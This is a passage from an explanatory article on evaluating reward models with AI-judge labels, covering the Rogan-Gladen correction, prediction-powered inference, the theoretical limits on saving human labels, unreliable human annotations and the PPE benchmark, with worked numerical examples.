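Lee and colleagues derive when the correction beats this simpler use of the human labels. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 85.4%, even in the most favorable case, where the model is right half the time. A judge with 90% on both helps only if the model's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

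The correction does remove the bias. In 10,000 simulated evaluations for each level of true accuracy, the corrected intervals contained the truth about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few levels. On Chatbot Arena, the team ranked six models by win rate and counted how often the ranking exactly matched the one from human votes:

| Judge | Share of votes for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
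|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already mostly right, so with a small calibration sample, the correction added more error from noise than it removed by reducing bias. In a related test with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, while the two best models' win rates were about 6 points apart.

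### A separate calibration for each reward model

For a reward model, the response to grade is its choice between two responses. The choice is correct if the model picked the better response, and the AI label "accepts" the choice if it agrees with it. Measuring the AI judge's accuracy once, say at 90% in both directions, and using that figure for every reward model assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the reward model's. The reward model in the running example was right on 80% of pairs but shared all of the judge's errors, so its corrected score was 100%.

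The right inputs are the rate at which the labels agree with this reward model when it is right, and the rate at which they disagree with it when it is wrong. Of 1,000 pairs, it is right on 800, and the labels agree every time. It is wrong on 200, and the labels disagree on only 100 of those. With a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 50%, the formula gives (0.9 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.5, which is the correct 80%. The same method works at any shared-error rate:

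| Shared-error rate | Agreement with the labels | Corrected with the judge's overall accuracy | Labels agree when the reward model is right | Labels disagree when it is wrong | Corrected with these two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (independent) | 74% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 92.5% | 96% | 65% | 80% |
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 80% |

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) likewise defines both rates separately for each model under evaluation. This doesn't require new human labels for each model, because once people have decided which response in a pair is better, their verdict can be used to calibrate the AI labels for any reward model that scores the pair.

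### Prediction-powered inference

There is a simpler way to use the same data. Angelopoulos and colleagues published it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. For a reward model, the estimate is

(agreement with AI labels on the full benchmark) + (agreement with human labels − agreement with AI labels, on the audit sample)

Suppose the benchmark has 10,000 AI labels, and both people and the AI judge label another 500 pairs chosen at random from the same source. The reward model that shares all of the judge's errors agrees with 90% of the 10,000 labels. On the 500 audited pairs, it should agree with about 450 AI labels and 400 human ones. The second term is therefore about −10 points, and the estimate is about 80%. The estimate doesn't require knowing or assuming how many errors the reward model and the judge share, because the audit directly measures the effect of those errors on the score.

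The standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for the 500 human labels alone. It is smaller because the second term varies little, since agreement with human labels differs from agreement with AI labels only on the tenth of pairs where the AI label is wrong. At other shared-error rates the standard error is at most 1.5 points. Adding the AI labels therefore makes the estimate from 500 human labels as precise as one from roughly 750 to 850 human labels alone.

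The Rogan-Gladen correction, calibrated for this reward model on the same 500 pairs, has a standard error of 2.1 points, which is larger than the standard error from the human labels alone. The correction uses the audit only to estimate the two rates, and doesn't use how often the reward model was right on the audited pairs.

Prediction-powered inference needs a random audit sample. In this example, the reward model disagrees with the judge only when the judge is right. If people checked only the disagreements, as in the chlamydia studies, they would find no wrong labels and the estimate would stay at 90%. With random audits, the method performed well in the simulation by Ameur and colleagues.

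An old audit can also mislead. Lee and colleagues simulated a language model that answered 50% of the test questions correctly but did better or worse on the calibration sample. If it was right on 75% of the calibration sample, prediction-powered inference would put its test accuracy at 60%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 50%, because it uses the calibration sample only to estimate how the judge treats correct and incorrect responses, which the simulation kept fixed.

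An AI judge makes more mistakes on hard material, so its error rate may change between real benchmarks. The earlier example with tricky pairs suggests that the resulting error is small. If a new benchmark has 30% tricky pairs instead of 15%, the reward model's true accuracy falls to 72.9%. With the audit from the old benchmark, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives 72.4% and prediction-powered inference gives 74.8%. The Rogan-Gladen correction is therefore the better choice for reusing an old audit, though prediction-powered inference is better with a fresh random one.

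Ranking reward models takes more human labels than scoring a single one. The AI labels ranked the earlier reward models A and B in the wrong order. With 500 human labels, prediction-powered inference would on average estimate A's lead at the correct 4 points, but the margin of error would be about 4.4 points if the two models' errors are otherwise independent. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 3,400 human labels.

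### How much the AI labels helped in practice

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, tested a version that gives the AI labels an adjustable weight, λ:

λ × (agreement with AI labels on the full benchmark) + average over the audit of (agreement with human label − λ × agreement with AI label)

A weight of 1 gives the method above, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The data determine the best weight. In the running example, the best weight is about 0.63 for a reward model whose errors are independent of the judge's, and using it cuts the standard error from 1.46 to 1.26 points.

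In their first experiment, Boyeau and colleagues estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers, using each classifier's confidence in its own answers in place of labels from a separate judge. Although these confidence scores were hardly independent of the classifiers being evaluated, the method stayed unbiased and increased the effective number of human labels by about 50%.

The gain was smaller for chatbots. The team took about 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 language models, hid most of them, and used GPT-4o-mini's preferences on all the comparisons. Adding these AI preferences to the remaining human votes was as good as having 20% to 25% more of them, and the gain reached at most 35% with other judges. In a third experiment, on predicting the effects of protein mutations, the unweighted version did worse than the human labels alone, but the weighted version gained about 50%. *Adaptive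 Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) presents a method that adjusts its reliance on AI labels as evidence about their quality comes in, and falls back on human labels if the AI labels are poor.

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test that has at most about a 5% chance of passing a model that should fail. It estimates the judge's two rates from a small human-labelled sample, uses them to convert the limit into a limit on how often the judge gives a failure verdict, and then lowers that second limit to allow for uncertainty in the estimates.

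Suppose a reward model must be wrong on less than 25% of pairs, and the AI labels disagree with 90% of its wrong choices and 10% of its right ones. A reward model exactly at the limit would disagree with 30% of the labels. With 10,000 AI labels and 100 human ones, 25 of them on pairs that the reward model gets wrong, the observed error rate it needs in order to pass depends on what the developer knows:

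| Evidence | Highest observed error rate that passes |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 17.9% |
| AI labels, with the two rates estimated from the human labels | 18.8% |
| AI labels, with the two rates known exactly | 24.1% |

Feng and colleagues call the difference between the last two rows the oracle gap. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot responses, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually detected safe models more often than their own test did, but didn't eliminate the gap either. They defend their test as a way to diagnose the judge, because it shows which kind of mistake the judge makes. They also warn against using the same human labels to choose a judge and to run the test, since the chosen judge may have done well on that sample only by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's two rates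 into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output.

### Why the savings are limited

Developers of a new model often have no better model to judge it. Dorner and colleagues show how badly uncorrected AI labels can fail in this situation. Suppose the labels are right on 90% of pairs, and two reward models are right on all of those pairs plus some of the others. One is right on 95% of all pairs and the other on 98%. The first agrees with 95% of the labels and the second with only 92%, because every extra correct choice contradicts a wrong label. Ranking such models by their agreement with the labels therefore puts the most accurate one last.

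Human labels can correct the ranking, but Dorner and colleagues prove that AI labels then save at most half of the human work. For preference pairs, the result applies if the judge is no more accurate than the reward model and both do at least as well as chance. It covers every unbiased method that relies on a random audit and treats the items alike, however many AI labels there are. The gain from the AI labels, as a multiple of the human sample, is at most

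1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts about a pair: whether the reward model is right, and whether it agrees with the AI label.

Consider a reward model and a judge that are wrong equally often and never on the same pair. The reward model's mistakes all appear as disagreements with the labels, but so do the judge's mistakes, and there are just as many of them. Half of the disagreements are false alarms, which keeps ρ² just below one half and the gain just below 2. Shared errors make the labels less useful still. If both are right on 90% of pairs, the gain is:

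| Shared-error rate | What each human label is worth with unlimited AI labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 (independent) | 1.64 |
| 0.3 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the reward model agrees with every AI label, so the labels contain no information about which of its choices are wrong. After the correction, errors shared by the reward model and the AI labeller no longer inflate the score, but they can still mean that the evaluation needs as many human labels as it would without the AI labels.

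Dorner and colleagues calculated the highest possible gain on two real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert judges of chatbot responses, it stayed below 2. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a plain verdict raised the gain, to slightly above 2 for a model five points less accurate than the judge. These models are old, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model under test, not on how good either one is.

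Many reward models are smaller than the AI judges that label their benchmarks, and the limit is looser for them. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the reward model, as in the running example, the gain could in theory reach 4. The actual gain in that example is about 2.1 if the errors are independent and about 1.8 if the reward model shares all of the judge's errors. Larger gains are most likely where judging is much easier than the task itself.

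### When the human labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If they aren't, the corrected score only estimates how often the reward model agrees with people.

The agreement rates in the legal benchmark by Huang and colleagues suggested that annotators might be wrong on about 9% of pairs. If a reward model is right on 80% of pairs and human errors occur at that rate, independently of the model's, the corrected score would be 74.6% on average. The raw score against AI labels with 10% independent errors was 74%, so the audit would have raised it by only 0.6 percentage points. An audit is worth paying for only if the human labels are clearly better than the AI labels, which may require experts, more time per pair, or several annotators who discuss their disagreements.

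Even expert labels can be unreliable. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) studied ratings of classroom teaching, on which expert raters often disagreed. Some language models did better than humans by standard measures. Using methods that account for unreliable labels, Hardy found that these models relied on spurious correlations and that both the models and the human raters had racial biases.

A model can agree with a human rater more often than another person does without being more accurate. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 68% of items. A model that is also right 80% of the time but shares half of one rater's mistakes agrees with that rater on 80% of items. Reward models trained on human preferences could easily learn to share annotators' mistakes.

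Some items have no single right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why human ratings vary. Raters may interpret the question differently, be careless, or find two answers reasonable but have to pick one. In the third case, a person and an AI judge can see an item the same way and still give opposite answers, for instance if the person tends to call borderline comments toxic and the judge tends not to.

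Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. The final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with the fuller ratings. They point out that prediction-powered inference has the same weakness, because it relies on one human label per item.

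Suppose the two responses are equally good in 10% of preference pairs, and people choose between them at random. A perfect reward model would then agree with human labels only 95% of the time. If people instead usually choose the longer response, a reward model that does the same could score close to 100% without being any better. Letting annotators answer "equally good" and leaving those pairs out of the score would remove most of this effect.

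### A benchmark with no AI labels

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, avoided AI labels. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users on responses from 20 language models, and the accuracy measure for this part leaves out ties. The second contains 2,555 prompts from five existing benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from one language model, and a program checks every response, for example by running code or comparing the final answer with a key.

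The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of the human votes. GPT-4o, as an AI judge, agreed with 67.7%, and a group of AI judges with 68.6%. Errors in the votes probably lower these scores as much as the models' own errors do. If a quarter of the votes were wrong, independently of the reward models' errors, a perfect reward model would score 75%, and a true gap of four points between two reward models would appear as two. The benchmark could still detect a two-point gap, because with this many votes a single score has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

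More votes don't remove a preference that most voters share, such as one for a certain style. Users also vote on answers to their own questions, and they often can't tell whether a confident answer is true.

In the automatically checked part, style doesn't affect the labels, but the prompts must have answers that a program can check, which leaves out advice, most writing and most open-ended conversation. This part also compares only correct responses with incorrect ones, so it can't test whether a reward model prefers the clearer of two correct explanations. A response can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions. To reduce lucky guesses, the team generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. Answer keys can also be wrong, as Land and Bikel found in MMLU-Pro, one of the five sources.

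Frick and colleagues then tested which part better predicts training results. They used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and collected 12,190 new votes on the resulting models. Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, and the benchmark's correlation with the outcome reached 0.77. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome for these nine reward models.

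Part of that success may come from using Chatbot Arena votes both in the benchmark and to judge the trained language models. If voters like a certain style, a reward model that favors it will do well on the benchmark and also produce a language model that wins votes. When the team adjusted the votes on the trained models for style, the human part of the benchmark became slightly less predictive, while the automatically checked part didn't change. The two reward models that produced the best language models, both called Athene, also came from a project that included several of PPE's authors. With only nine reward models and one training method, the experiment is too small to show which kind of label is more predictive.
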